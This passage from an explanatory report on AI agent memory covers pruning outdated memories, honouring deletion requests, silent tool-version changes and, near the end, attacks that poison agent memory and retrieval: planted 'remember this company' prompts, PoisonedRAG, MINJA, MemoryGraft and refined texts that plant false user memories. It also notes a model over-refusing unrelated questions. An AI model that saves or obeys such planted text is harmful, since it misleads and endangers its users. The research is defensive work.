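An operator can try both policies on questions with known answers and use the one that does better. Vinayaka simulated this by treating the six error levels as separate deployments. At each level, Vinayaka used half of the 204 questions to choose the policy and the other half to test the choice. The rule was to drop outdated memories if this improved accuracy on the first half, and otherwise to keep all memories without labels.

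Across all six levels, this gate scored 65.5%. Always dropping scored 64.1%, while always keeping everything scored 58.3% with labels and 56.9% without. Making the best choice at every level would have scored 66.2%.

The gate's lead over always dropping is about 9 answers out of 612, a total that counts the same 102 questions six times. The two policies were identical at the three levels with the best labels, so the size of the lead depends on how many levels with bad labels go into the average. The gate also chose wrongly once, when dropping did about one answer worse on the first half of the questions but 3.9 points better on the second half. An operator with only 100 test questions can easily make the same mistake when the two policies are close.

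The study has other limits. A single author wrote the test from templates, and real customers phrase things less predictably. The label errors were random, whereas a real resolver tends to repeat the same kind of mistake. The memories for each question were chosen in advance, so the test doesn't cover search failures. In a check on 100 new questions from FactConsolidation, dropping memories gained 3 points, which could be chance.

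### A rule for when to drop

The choice for a single memory depends on how likely it is to be outdated and on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the memory is outdated, c_drop the cost of a false drop and c_keep the cost of a false keep. Dropping the memory is a mistake only if it is still valid, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_drop. Keeping it is a mistake only if it is outdated, so the expected cost is p × c_keep. Dropping is therefore cheaper when

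(1 − p) × c_drop < p × c_keep

which rearranges to

p > c_drop / (c_drop + c_keep).

If dropping a current memory is as harmful as keeping an outdated one, the agent should drop a memory that is more than 50% likely to be outdated. If dropping a current memory is three times as harmful, the threshold is 75%.

The harm from a mistake varies from one memory to another. If the agent wrongly drops the customer's note about latex, she may get a rash, so the agent should drop the note only if the note is almost certainly wrong. If the agent wrongly drops her address, it can ask her for it again, which is a much smaller problem than sending a parcel to the wrong city. For the address, c_drop is therefore smaller than c_keep, and the threshold is below 50%.

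The threshold should also be higher for erasing a memory than for leaving it out of one answer. A wrongly erased memory is missing from every later answer, while a copy in an archive limits the mistake to the present one. (If the customer herself asks the shop to delete something, these costs don't decide the matter.)

An accuracy threshold for the resolver, such as 95%, can't replace this calculation, because overall accuracy counts false drops and false keeps equally and includes many memories that no question depends on. Vinayaka's rule-based program got 81% of labels right, but dropping memories based on its labels gained nothing with GPT-4o-mini. With random errors and 83% of labels right, dropping gained 7.4 points.

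Suppose the shop has 1,000 memories, of which 50 are outdated. A resolver marks 80 as outdated, but only 40 of those are. If wrongly dropping a memory carries a penalty of 3 and wrongly keeping one carries a penalty of 1, this resolver's total penalty is 130, from 40 wrong drops and 10 wrong keeps. A resolver that marks nothing as outdated has a total penalty of 50, because it wrongly keeps all 50 outdated memories.

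| | Marks 80 as superseded | Marks none |
|---|---|---|
| False drops | 40 | 0 |
| False keeps | 10 | 50 |
| Labels that are right | 95% | 95% |
| Total cost | 130 | 50 |

Both resolvers are 95% accurate, but one marks 80 memories to drop, and following it results in more than twice the loss of following the other. Only half of the memories it marks are outdated, which is below the 75% threshold.

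The operator should check a sample of the memories that the resolver marks as superseded, separately for each kind of memory. Suppose 90 out of 100 marked addresses are out of date, but only 50 out of 100 marked preferences are. If the operator requires at least 75% of the marks to be correct, the agent should drop the marked addresses and keep the preferences.

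## Deleting what a user asks the agent to forget

In March, the customer told the shop's agent that she has diabetes and needs shoes that don't rub. In June, she asks it to forget about the diabetes. The agent's note about it is still accurate, so the methods for dropping outdated memories would leave it in place, but the agent should delete it because she asked.

In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this task memory unlearning. The agent has to remove everything the request covers and keep the rest, including the other health fact it has stored about her, that latex gives her a rash. It must also still be able to learn similar facts, such as a bunion she mentions next month.

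When a user asks an agent to forget something, the agent has to delete the record, not just leave it out of answers or let it fade. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, points out that a faded record stays in storage, and the right question can still retrieve it.

In the European Union, the customer's request may also have legal force. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data without undue delay on certain grounds. For example, the organisation may no longer need the data, or the person may withdraw the consent it relied on. The right has exceptions, such as for data the organisation must keep by law. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, so it can include a summary the agent wrote about the customer as well as her own message.

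### Where copies survive

By June, the agent may hold the fact in four places:

| Place | Text |
|---|---|
| Original message | "I have diabetes, so I need shoes that don't rub. I take a size 39." |
| Extracted fact | "Has diabetes" |
| Summary of the conversation | "Has diabetes, takes a size 39, prefers Saturday delivery" |
| Conclusion in her profile | "Recommend footwear for diabetics", based on her message and an order for seamless socks |

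Deleting the message leaves the other three copies. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a claim in a user's profile can stay active after the system deletes the conversation it came from. Her request can even add another copy if the agent saves "please forget that I have diabetes" like any other message.

Commercial assistants give users some control over these copies. According to *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), ChatGPT users can delete whole conversations or remove information from memory summaries, and Copilot users can delete conversations and individual saved facts. Deleting a single message wouldn't be enough, because later replies in the same conversation may repeat its contents.

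Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, measured how much survives deletion. They planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in long conversations and had an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, write the agent's memory. The model copied 60 of the secrets word for word into its facts and summaries. They then deleted the original messages in the ordinary way, searched for the secrets as a thief with all the files would, and recovered 70 of the 71. Besides the model's own copies, deleted text can remain in unused parts of the database file and in the search index. They also found that one version of Mem0 writes the text of a deleted memory into a history table.

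Encrypting each message with its own key and then destroying the key made the data left in the files unreadable, but 67 secrets could still be recovered from what the model had written.

The LinEra system also encrypts each memory the model writes, using a key that depends on the keys of everything the model could see at the time. Destroying the key to one message makes every memory written from it unreadable, including old copies in backups, without anyone having to find them first. None of the 71 secrets was recoverable.

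The drawback is that LinEra also erases memories that have nothing to do with the secret, if the model had the message in view when it wrote them. If the model wrote a memory from f messages and users delete a random share p of all messages, the memory survives with probability

(1 − p)^f.

If each message has a 1% chance of being deleted, a memory written from four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, and one written from 100 messages has a 37% chance. In the experiment, deleting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of the model's memories when the model summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. The agent can rewrite the lost memories from the remaining messages, but this takes more model calls.

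### When other messages give the fact away

Suppose the agent has deleted all four copies. The customer once asked whether a running belt would hold a glucose meter, and she has had a parcel delivered to a diabetes clinic. She might have bought the belt for someone else, and she might work at the clinic, but together the two records suggest that she has diabetes.

According to *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an agent forgetting such a fact must delete every statement of it and at least one record from every combination that reveals it. Suppose the question about the glucose meter reveals the fact when combined with either the clinic's address or the seamless socks. Deleting the question breaks both combinations, while deleting the clinic's address leaves the one with the socks.

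They designed 456 secrets of this kind and hid them in long invented conversations. They then deleted each statement of a secret and everything derived from it, and gave a model the surviving records that bore on the secret. The model still picked the right answer from four options for 85% to 99% of the secrets, depending on the memory system and the model. After they deleted ten more messages per secret, chosen by a language model, 39% to 76% of the secrets were still recoverable, mainly because the search for messages to delete missed much of the evidence.

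An agent that can't answer a question may still hold the fact in its memory. In a simple store of single messages, after the extra deletions, the agent revealed only 8% to 11% of the secrets when it had to search its memory, but the same model worked out 41% to 46% when given the relevant records.

Zhang and colleagues gave each secret about eight supporting messages, so their results don't show how often such messages appear in ordinary conversations. It is also unclear how many of these messages a customer would want deleted. She may still want the agent to know about her sock order, and the shop may need the record, so the agent should ask her before deleting it.

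### Asking in conversation

Xie and colleagues built a test called BEMULA from 50 invented dialogues, with 135 deletion requests and 1,742 questions. The requests are of six types:

- 32 concern a single fact.
- 23 concern a combination of facts.
- 26 concern a whole category, such as everything about the user's finances.
- 20 concern a period of time.
- 13 concern a conclusion that the user never stated, such as how long she has lived in her home.
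- 21 replace an old value with a new one.

Each dialogue has a control version with small talk in place of the requests. A system earns credit for forgetting a fact only if it could give that fact in the control version. Otherwise, a system that never stored anything would appear to forget perfectly. The rule does not apply when a request replaces a value.

After a request to forget a fact, the researchers ask for the fact directly and then in five other ways, some of which approach it indirectly while others try to persuade the agent to reveal it. They also ask about three unrelated facts and test whether the system can learn a new fact of the same kind. Including the control question, there are eleven questions for a request about one fact, and the system must get all eleven right to pass.

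They tested six memory systems, and also a model with the whole dialogue in its prompt. LangMem with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did best, passing 2 of the 135 requests (1.5%). Most systems passed none. The standard is strict, since a system with an independent 90% chance of getting each question right would pass only 31% of the single-fact requests. But the scores on the separate parts were also low. In each cell below, the first figure is for GPT-5.6-Luna and the second is for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

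| System | Direct questions passed | Indirect questions passed | Unrelated facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dialogue in the prompt | 26.8% / 53.6% | 27.6% / 32.9% | 73.3% / 46.0% |
| LangMem | 37.9% / 40.6% | 25.6% / 35.7% | 20.0% / 74.0% |
| A-MEM | 33.0% / 29.5% | 24.7% / 21.2% | 59.3% / 54.0% |
| LightMem | 17.9% / 12.9% | 18.0% / 10.4% | 88.0% / 94.0% |
| SimpleMem | 16.1% / 17.9% | 18.7% / 20.0% | 82.7% / 84.7% |
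| Ordinary RAG | 14.7% / 12.5% | 12.9% / 11.8% | 67.3% / 64.7% |
| Mem0 | 8.5% / 17.0% | 4.7% / 12.6% | 80.0% / 86.7% |

The four lowest-ranked systems mostly left the fact recoverable. Ordinary RAG saves the request as one more message and deletes nothing. LightMem revises its memories only between conversations, and SimpleMem never edits a note after writing it. Xie and colleagues describe Mem0 as able to delete facts during a conversation, but with GPT-5.6-Luna it forgot none of the single facts. If they used a version from after April 2026, when Mem0 switched to only adding facts, that would explain the result. An ordinary question from another angle was usually enough to recover a fact from these systems.

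Other systems failed to recall facts that users hadn't asked them to forget. With GPT-5.6-Luna, LangMem deleted some of these facts, such as a user's street address. Its 20.0% overstates how much it wrongly deleted, because it had stored only about half of the facts that users later asked it to forget, and had probably never stored many of the unrelated ones either. When DeepSeek had the whole dialogue in its prompt, it had no memory to delete from, but it was too cautious. It failed 81 questions about unrelated facts, and in 66 of them it replied that it didn't have the information.

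With these two models, every system passed at least 61.9% of the direct questions about replaced values. But the old value usually remained in memory, and no system passed more than 30.5% of the indirect questions. Requests to delete everything in a category or from a period of time were the hardest, since they require the system to find many separate memories.

BEMULA scores only what the agent says, so an agent that kept a fact but never revealed it would get a perfect score for forgetting. Language models wrote the dialogues and graded the answers, though a person agreed with the grades on 98 of 100 sampled answers.

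### Calling the delete function

ForgetEval, the test by Yang mentioned in the last section, gives a more favourable impression. It has 1,000 basic cases and 385 adversarial ones, and Yang ran the adversarial cases on thirteen configurations of memory systems. In each case, the test program calls the system's own functions for replacing or removing memories, then searches the memory. The top ten results must leave out the deleted text and include the text that should remain. The test does not require an agent to answer a question.

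One of the stores, Lethe, is Yang's own. The table shows the percentage of cases passed in four of the ten categories and overall.

| Configuration | Same identifier, written differently | Same name, in another script | Different identifiers that start alike | Two facts in one sentence | All 385 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethe, no language model | 5 | 0 | 82 | 0 | 63.4 |
| Letta, no language model | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 52.7 |
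| A-MEM, model used when storing | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 56.9 |
| Mem0, model used when storing | 100 | 100 | 0 | 8 | 43.6 |
| Lethe, model used when deleting | 92 | 100 | 79 | 78 | 91.7 |
| LangGraph's store, model used when deleting | 100 | 100 | 79 | 85 | 93.2 |

(Letta and A-MEM lack a function that 75 of the cases require, and the last column counts those cases as failures.)

Yang attributes the perfect scores of A-MEM and Mem0 in the first two categories to the language model that reads each fact as the system stores it, since the model can recognise that two spellings of an account number refer to the same account. But Letta scored just as well by comparing embeddings, without a language model, and HippoRAG, which uses a model when storing facts, scored zero. Matching by similarity may therefore explain more than the language model does. It would also explain the zeros in the third category,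 since a search that treats two spellings as the same can easily treat two similar account numbers as the same and delete the wrong one.

A language model can work out what a deletion request was meant to cover when the deletion happens. Suppose one memory reads "Henry's phone is X and his email is Y". If the phone number changes, the model can rewrite the sentence and keep the email, whereas a simpler program would replace the whole memory. Adding DeepSeek-V3 at this step raised the overall score of Yang's system, Lethe, by 28 points and that of LangGraph's store by 30, so the gain doesn't depend on Lethe. Qwen2.5-72B added only about 13 points to each. The model made little difference to Lethe on identifiers that start alike, where Lethe already scored 82% without one.

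DeepSeek-V3 had also drafted 253 of the 385 cases, which could have favoured it, but the gains were larger on the cases that people wrote. Performance was much worse on 77 cases from four outside contributors. Lethe passed 45.5% of these with the model and 33.8% without it, while LangGraph's store passed 50.6% with it and 32.5% without. Yang attributes some of the failures to flaws in the scoring and to deletion commands that were too broad.

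### Why the two tests give different impressions

Mem0 passed 68.3% of ForgetEval's adversarial cases when run without a language model, but at most 17.0% of BEMULA's direct questions when run with the two models above. In ForgetEval, software sends the system a delete command with the words to search for. In BEMULA, the system has to detect a request in the middle of a conversation, determine what it covers and act on it. Many systems have no way to do that, even if their delete function works.

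ForgetEval is also easier to pass than BEMULA. It checks the top ten search results for specific text, so it can miss a summary that paraphrases the fact or a copy that ranks lower. In BEMULA, a request fails if the answer to any of the six questions about the fact reveals it, or if the system has lost any unrelated fact that the test checks.

This suggests that developers should have the agent recognise deletion requests and pass them to the delete function, instead of relying on the memory system to pick them up from the conversation. A language model can then help decide which memories the request covers. Neither benchmark checks backups or leftover database files, so a good score on both wouldn't show that the data is gone.

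### A deletion test

A developer can combine these methods in a test with an invented customer:

1. Give the agent the customer's messages and let it write its facts, summary and profile. Make a backup and several copies of the memory.
2. In a control copy, ask whether she has diabetes. If the agent doesn't know, it never stored the fact properly, and the test can't show whether it forgets.
3. In a second copy, have the customer ask the agent to forget her diabetes. In a third, call the delete function directly.
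4. Look for the fact in all four places, and in the search index, history tables and logs.
5. In a new conversation, ask the agent about the fact directly and in several other ways.
6. Give a language model every surviving record about the customer and ask whether she has diabetes, with "can't tell" as an option. This finds facts that the agent's own search misses.
7. Check that the agent still knows her shoe size, her preference for Saturday delivery and her reaction to latex.
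8. Tell it that she has a bunion, and ask about that in a later conversation.
9. Repeat steps 4 to 6 after the agent next rewrites its summaries, and again after restoring the backup, because either could bring the fact back.

Suppose the results are as follows:

| Check | Customer asks in conversation | Software calls the delete function |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | Still there | Deleted |
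| Extracted fact | Deleted | Deleted |
| Summary | Still there | Still there |
| Conclusion in profile | Still there | Still there |
| Agent's answer to a direct question | "I don't have that information" | "I don't have that information" |
| Model given all surviving records | Says she has diabetes | Says she has diabetes |
| Size, Saturday delivery and latex | All known | All known |
| Bunion | Remembered | Remembered |

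The fact survives in three places after the conversation and in two after the function call, but a developer who asked only the direct question would conclude that both methods work. The difference between the columns shows that the agent isn't passing the whole request to the delete function, and that the function doesn't delete text the model derived from the message.

In the third copy, the original message is already gone, so if the agent deleted the summary as well, it would lose her size and her preference for Saturday delivery. The agent should instead rewrite the summary as "Takes a size 39, prefers Saturday delivery" and delete the conclusion from her profile. The developer can then repeat the test with other facts and differently worded requests. Even if 30 independent trials all pass, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10%.

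## When the agent's tools change

The delete function in that test is one of the agent's tools. To use a tool properly, the agent has to know the tool's name, what it does, which arguments it takes (the information sent with a call), and what happens if one is missing. This knowledge can go out of date, just as a returns policy can.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a server to offer tools to an agent. The program that runs the agent gets a list of tools from the server, shows the model each tool's name, description and arguments, and sends the model's calls back to the server.

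### Changes that cause errors and changes that don't

Suppose the shop's order system has a refund tool that takes an order number and an optional amount. If its developers rename "order_number" to "order_id", the agent's next call fails with an error, and the agent can look up the new name. Changes like this are common. In October 2025, GitHub (2025), which hosts software projects, merged several of its MCP server's tools and told users that a missing tool had probably moved into a new one or out of the default set.

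Now suppose a call that doesn't specify an amount used to refund only the price of the shoes, but after an update it also refunds the delivery charge. The agent sends the same call, and the order system accepts it. A customer who should get $80 gets $86, and the agent has no sign that anything went wrong.

### One call with two opposite effects

GitHub made a silent change of this kind in June 2026. Its server has a tool that creates a repository, which holds a project's code and history, and an optional argument called "private" controls who can see it. A call that left out this argument created a public repository in version 1.3 but creates a private one in version 1.4. SamMorrowDrums (2026) proposed the change in *fix(repos): default create_repository to private when visibility omitted*, out of worry that agents could expose source code by accident. The argument's old description didn't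 mention a default, so GitHub added the new default to it.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, show that repositories can still become public by accident. Suppose an agent reads in the version 1.4 description that repositories are private by default, so it leaves "private" out of its call. If the call then reaches a server running version 1.3, the repository is public. The call contains only the tool's name and arguments, so the server can't determine which version it was written for. A call written for 1.3 that runs on 1.4 makes a repository private when someone wanted it public, which is much less serious.

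Kim and Kang produced such mix-ups in three ways, recording the effects locally so that they created no real repositories:

- They changed a tool while a call was waiting for permission. This test used an invented tool and GPT-5.6 Sol. The server sent a notice that its tools had changed, but the agent's software kept the call it already had. All 12 calls held in this way had the new effect.
- They ran two copies of each version of GitHub's server and divided calls among them at random, as can happen during a gradual update. Whenever a call written for 1.4 reached a copy of 1.3, it asked for a public repository.
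- They had a model write a call for 1.4 and then rolled every server back to 1.3 before releasing it. Every call held during the rollback asked for a public repository.

The GitHub tests used the published versions of the server, so they show that the problem is real, but not how often it occurs. In Kim and Kang's examples from published releases, the danger usually comes from going from the new version to the old one, because the updates fixed security problems. An operator who updates every server at once and never rolls back is much less exposed.

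### Tying a call to the version it was written for

The agent's software could check whether the tool's description has changed between when the model writes a call and when the call runs, and stop if it has. That would catch the GitHub case, but Kim and Kang also found versions that behave differently even though their relevant descriptions are the same. One version of DBHub, which connects agents to databases, can change data even in read-only mode, while a later version rejects the same call. An older version of a server for Git, a program that tracks changes to code, wrongly treats a certain argument as a command option and creates a file. The newer version rejects that argument.

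Formation-consistent dispatch records which version of a tool the model saw when it wrote a call. A gateway sends the call to that version for as long as it is available. The record can name one replacement, but only if an analysis of the replacement's source code shows that this particular call would do nothing beyond what its approval allows. The gateway uses the replacement only after the operator has fully retired the original. Just before the tool acts, a final check confirms that the right version is running.

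The test used six calls written for GitHub's version 1.4, which was then retired, leaving only 1.3. Three calls explicitly requested a private repository, and three omitted the privacy argument. A rule that allowed only the original version blocked all six. A rule that accepted 1.3 for everything completed all six, but the three that omitted the argument requested public repositories. The new method completed the three explicit calls and blocked the others.

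On a single machine, the checks add less than half a millisecond per call. In a test on several cloud servers, they added about 10 milliseconds when calls came one at a time, and with 32 calls at once, throughput fell to 63% of what it was without them. The delay hardly matters for most agents, which spend seconds waiting for the model. The labor is probably a bigger burden, because someone has to write and review a profile of what each tool's code can do. Four profiles worked unchanged for 29 of 32 releases, but a person had to review the other three because DBHub's developers had moved the relevant code. The checks also can't catch an effect that is missing from the profile.

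The method also can't help an agent that relies on an outdated memory. If the shop's agent has saved the note "leave out the amount to refund only the shoes", it may write the wrong call even after seeing the new description, and the gateway will still deliver that call to the right version.

### Repairs that run but give wrong results

An application programming interface (API) is a set of calls that one program offers to others. When an API changes, developers may ask a language model to repair the programs that use it. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied how often a wrong repair passes pre-release checks. The researchers wrote 73 tasks, 66 based on 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and the database program SQLite. The other seven were controls that the changes didn't affect.

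One of the changes made Python's sum function more accurate, so its totals no longer matched those in an existing ledger. For ten payments of 0.1, Python 3.9 returns 0.9999999999999999, while Python 3.12 returns 1.0. Both versions return 3.75 for payments of 1.5 and 2.25, so a test with those numbers would not detect the change.

In the main experiments, the models built their repairs by choosing from prepared pieces of code, so the researchers could run every possible repair and compare it with hidden tests. A check that used only typical inputs passed 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input, written from the release notes to test the documented change, reduced this to 6.5%.

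The 41.0% is a share of the possible wrong repairs, not of the repairs that models make. It depends on which pieces of code are available, and was 27.8% with a larger selection. Each figure in the table shows how often, in 456 attempts, a model ended with a wrong repair that passed the check.

| Model | Typical inputs only | With one input from the release notes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 21.5% | 5.3% |
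| gpt-oss-20b | 15.6% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 10.7% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 4.8% | 1.5% |

The extra input didn't reduce the number of correct repairs. It was less effective against wrong repairs that the researchers had selected for matching the old program on typical inputs. It missed 16.8% of those, though the models rarely chose them.

When three of the models wrote whole programs instead, GPT-5.6-luna made the fewest mistakes, but its mistakes were the hardest to catch. Among wrong programs that ran without errors on typical inputs, the extra input cut the share that passed from 52% to 11% for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71% to 48% for GPT-5.6-luna. The GPT-5.6-luna figures come from only 23 wrong programs.

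The models' own tests were a poor substitute. Tests written by gpt-oss-20b rejected 61 of its 94 correct programs because the model had got the expected outputs wrong. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by running the old program on the old software and using its outputs as the expected ones. A separate model, GPT-5.6-luna, saw the release notes and the requirements but not the program, and the test inputs it wrote reduced the 41.0% to 7.0%. When the researchers dropped the inputs for which the model thought the old output no longer applied, the figure rose to 15.7%, because it had often flagged the inputs that revealed the change.

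The researchers wrote the tasks and the hidden tests themselves, and an AI reviewer objected to 34 of the 73 sets of requirements, most often because it found them too strict. Removing the checks that drew the most objections didn't change any verdict. More generally, old outputs make a good answer key only if the old behavior is still wanted. For GitHub's tool, that key would require a public repository, which is the behavior the update was meant to end. Someone has to decide which results should stay the same before the old program can serve as a standard.

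### How much each kind of change hurts

Two other studies deliberately changed tools and measured how much worse agents did. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) changed only how tools were presented to the model, not what they did. It added outdated examples or marketing language to descriptions, renamed or reordered arguments, and added a similar tool that the task didn't need. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) made information about tools false or incomplete. For example, it rewrote a file reader's description to claim that the tool could open only certain types of file.

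| Study and model | Change | Tasks | Fall in success, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B | Altered description | 300 | 1.3 |
| | Renamed or reordered arguments | 300 | 0.7 |
| | Similar tool added | 300 | 4.7 |
| | All three | 300 | 5.0 |
| Xu and colleagues, Hunyuan-3-High | False description | 19 | 21.1 |
| | Option removed from a list | 6 | 16.7 |
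| | Nonexistent tool added | 23 | 4.3 |
| | Tool removed | 19 | 5.3 |

Changing the description was the most damaging edit in one study and did almost no harm in the other. A likely reason is that Chattopadhyay and colleagues left enough correct information for the model to work out the right call, whereas a false description can lead an agent to avoid a working tool or misuse it without causing an error. The numbers are also uncertain. Qwen's score on the unchanged tools varied by a point between runs, so its losses from altered descriptions and arguments could be noise. Hunyuan's 21.1-point loss is a net loss of four tasks out of 19, and each of the other three figures is a net loss of one.

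Besides changing tools in AgentPerturb, Xu and colleagues altered the user's request, the written procedures and the earlier conversation, in each case by removing information, adding irrelevant information or making some of it wrong. They tested ten models on 25 professional tasks, such as those of bankers and lawyers, and on 25 tasks that span several applications. Average scores fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on the professional tasks and from 25.0 to 18.4 on the others. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 6% of its score on the professional tasks and DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 47%.

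The researchers then read 30 runs in which DeepSeek V4 Flash failed a task it had completed before the change. In 27 of them, the agent never expressed doubt about a value or an answer, and it didn't say in any of the 30 that its instructions, context or tools might be wrong. These runs include all the kinds of change, so they don't show how often agents notice a changed tool in particular.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tested a way to repair calls. Software checks each call against the current description, and if the tool's name or a required argument is missing or wrong, it sends the model an error report and has it retry. This raised Qwen's accuracy with changed tools from 71.7% to 81.3% on one set of tasks and from 58.0% to 80.5% on another. Retrying without the error report added only 1 to 2 points. Some of the gain came from fixing mistakes that Qwen also made with the original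 tools. The repairs used 33% to 47% more tokens, and they did little for Llama 4 Scout, which often didn't name a tool. The check also can't catch a silent change. For example, a call that leaves out "private" fits both versions of GitHub's description, so it would pass.

### What an operator can do

The shop's operator can pin a tool, which means she keeps using one version until she has tested the next. Pinning prevents surprises, but it also keeps old faults, such as the public default in GitHub's version 1.3. She can pin only software she controls. When GitHub merged tools in 2025, the change applied both to the servers users ran themselves and to the one GitHub ran for them.

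She can also have the agent state every argument that matters, especially those that control who can see something, who receives it, how much money moves or what gets deleted. In Kim and Kang's tests, calls that explicitly set a repository to private were safe in both versions of GitHub's server. Stating an argument doesn't help if the server ignores it. An older version of Microsoft's server for its Azure cloud service always turns public network access on, so access might stay on even if the agent sets it to off.

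Rereading a tool's description shortly before calling the tool helps when the description has changed, but telling the model to reread it may not be enough. In eight trials where Kim and Kang gave this instruction, the agent's software never requested a new copy from the server. It is safer for the software to fetch the description itself and, if it has changed, have the model rewrite the call. The tool can still change between that check and the call, and rereading can't reveal a change the description leaves out.

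For such changes, the operator has to test what the call does, not just whether the tool accepts it. She could use the refund tool on a test order and check the amount. But if the test order had free delivery, both versions would refund $80 and the test would pass. She needs an order with a delivery charge, just as Chen and colleagues needed inputs aimed at the documented change. The agent can make the same comparison after a real refund, but it has to check beforehand if it can't undo the step.

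## Sources that have been falsified on purpose

So far, the shop's sources have mostly gone wrong by accident, but someone who would gain from a wrong answer may also falsify them. A competitor could post that the shop has closed, and a thief could try to have refunds sent to his own account. Neither has to break into the agent's software if he can write something the agent will read.

### Who can write to an agent's sources

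Anyone can publish a web page, and many websites accept edits or comments from strangers. Employees add documents to a company's collection, and customers and suppliers send messages and emails that the agent reads through its tools. If several users share one memory, each can affect what the agent retrieves for the others. The agent also writes to its own memory, and what it saves may come from any of these people.

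A false claim saved in an agent's memory can do harm long after the agent has read the source. Suppose an email to a shop falsely claims that the manager wants a copy of every invoice to go to an outside address. An agent without memory might send one invoice there. But one that saves the claim as the manager's preference may send every later invoice too, even after someone deletes the email. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example.

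*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that agents were easier to exploit if they wrote to and retrieved from memory more aggressively. Those habits also help an agent keep up with true changes.

### Companies that plant recommendations

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were trying to plant recommendations in the memories of AI assistants. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

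Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different requests of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools make it easy to add such a button to a website.

This is evidence of attempts but not of their effects, because Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the recommendation. It says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that some behavior reported earlier no longer occurs. Microsoft also sells the security software it suggests using to find these links.

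The request reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it, so a rule that lets an agent save only what its user says would not stop the request.

### False passages in a document collection

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose 100 factual questions and a wrong answer for each, such as that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. They added five short false texts per question to a collection of about 2.7 million passages. A system that retrieved the five closest passages for each question and answered using Google's PaLM 2 gave the chosen wrong answer 97% of the time. On two other collections, the figures were 99% and 91%.

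Five false texts among 2.7 million were enough because they only had to outrank other passages on the same question. On average, about 4.8 of the five passages that the model received were false. The experiment therefore shows how easily someone can fill the search results with false passages, and much less about how a model weighs one false passage against several true ones. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a later attack that uses only one false text per question.

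*RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by giving them text directly, without a search, and changing a single statement in it. It counted only questions that the model had answered correctly without any text. The table shows how often models adopted the false answer on one set of trivia questions. Each range covers three positions of the false statement in the text.

| Models | Told to trust the documents | Allowed to overrule them |
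|---|---|---|
| Seven large models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 20–25% | 8–13% |
| Four small open models | 34–43% | 23–28% |
| Four models trained to use search | 44–52% | 36–40% |

Letting a model overrule the documents is a simple defence, and with unaltered documents the seven large models averaged about 90% accuracy under either instruction. But the test used trivia questions, whose answers rarely change. For facts that do change, relying on the model's own knowledge has the drawbacks described earlier.

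### False records in an agent's memory

Early attacks on agent memory assumed that the attacker had a good deal of access. AgentPoison, from 2024, plants records that the agent retrieves whenever a request contains a particular phrase. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help* (2026) cites a success rate of at least 80% for this attack with less than 0.1% of the memory poisoned. However, the attacker has to be able to write directly to the memory and get the phrase into other people's requests.

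Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed both assumptions in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. In their attack, MINJA, the attacker is an ordinary user who only sends requests, and the agent writes the false records. They tested it on agents for online shopping, medical records and general questions, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In the medical tests, the false records linked one patient's number to another's, so a later question about the first patient would bring up the second patient's data. The attack got false records into memory 98.2% of the time and produced the intended false reasoning 76.8% of the time.

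MINJA works only when users share a memory. A shop that keeps a separate memory for each customer prevents this attack, unless the attacker takes over a customer's account.

In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) targeted agents that imitate their own past work. They built a memory of 110 records, 10 of which presented unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping data checks, as past successes. These false records made up 9% of the memory but 48% (23 of 48) of the records the agent retrieved for twelve ordinary requests. Srivastava and He conclude that the agent adopted the shortcuts, but they measured only which records it retrieved. The attack also requires the agent to run code it finds in a document, which a careful operator would be unlikely to allow.

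*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. Each document contained text meant to make the assistant save something untrue about its user, such as a preference for a certain brand. The simple version of this text imitated a user review. For the refined version, one language model kept rewriting the text while another criticised the failed attempts. The table shows how often the models saved false memories about the user's preferences or beliefs.

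| Model | Simple text | Refined text | Refined text, separate program manages memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 99.8% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 99% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 89% | 54% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 63% | 95% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79% | 96% | 86% |

The simple text almost never worked on the GPT and Claude models, so testing with it alone would have made them look safe. False memories meant to change the agent's later actions, such as where it uploads files, were harder to plant. Claude saved only 6.5% of those, even with the refined text.

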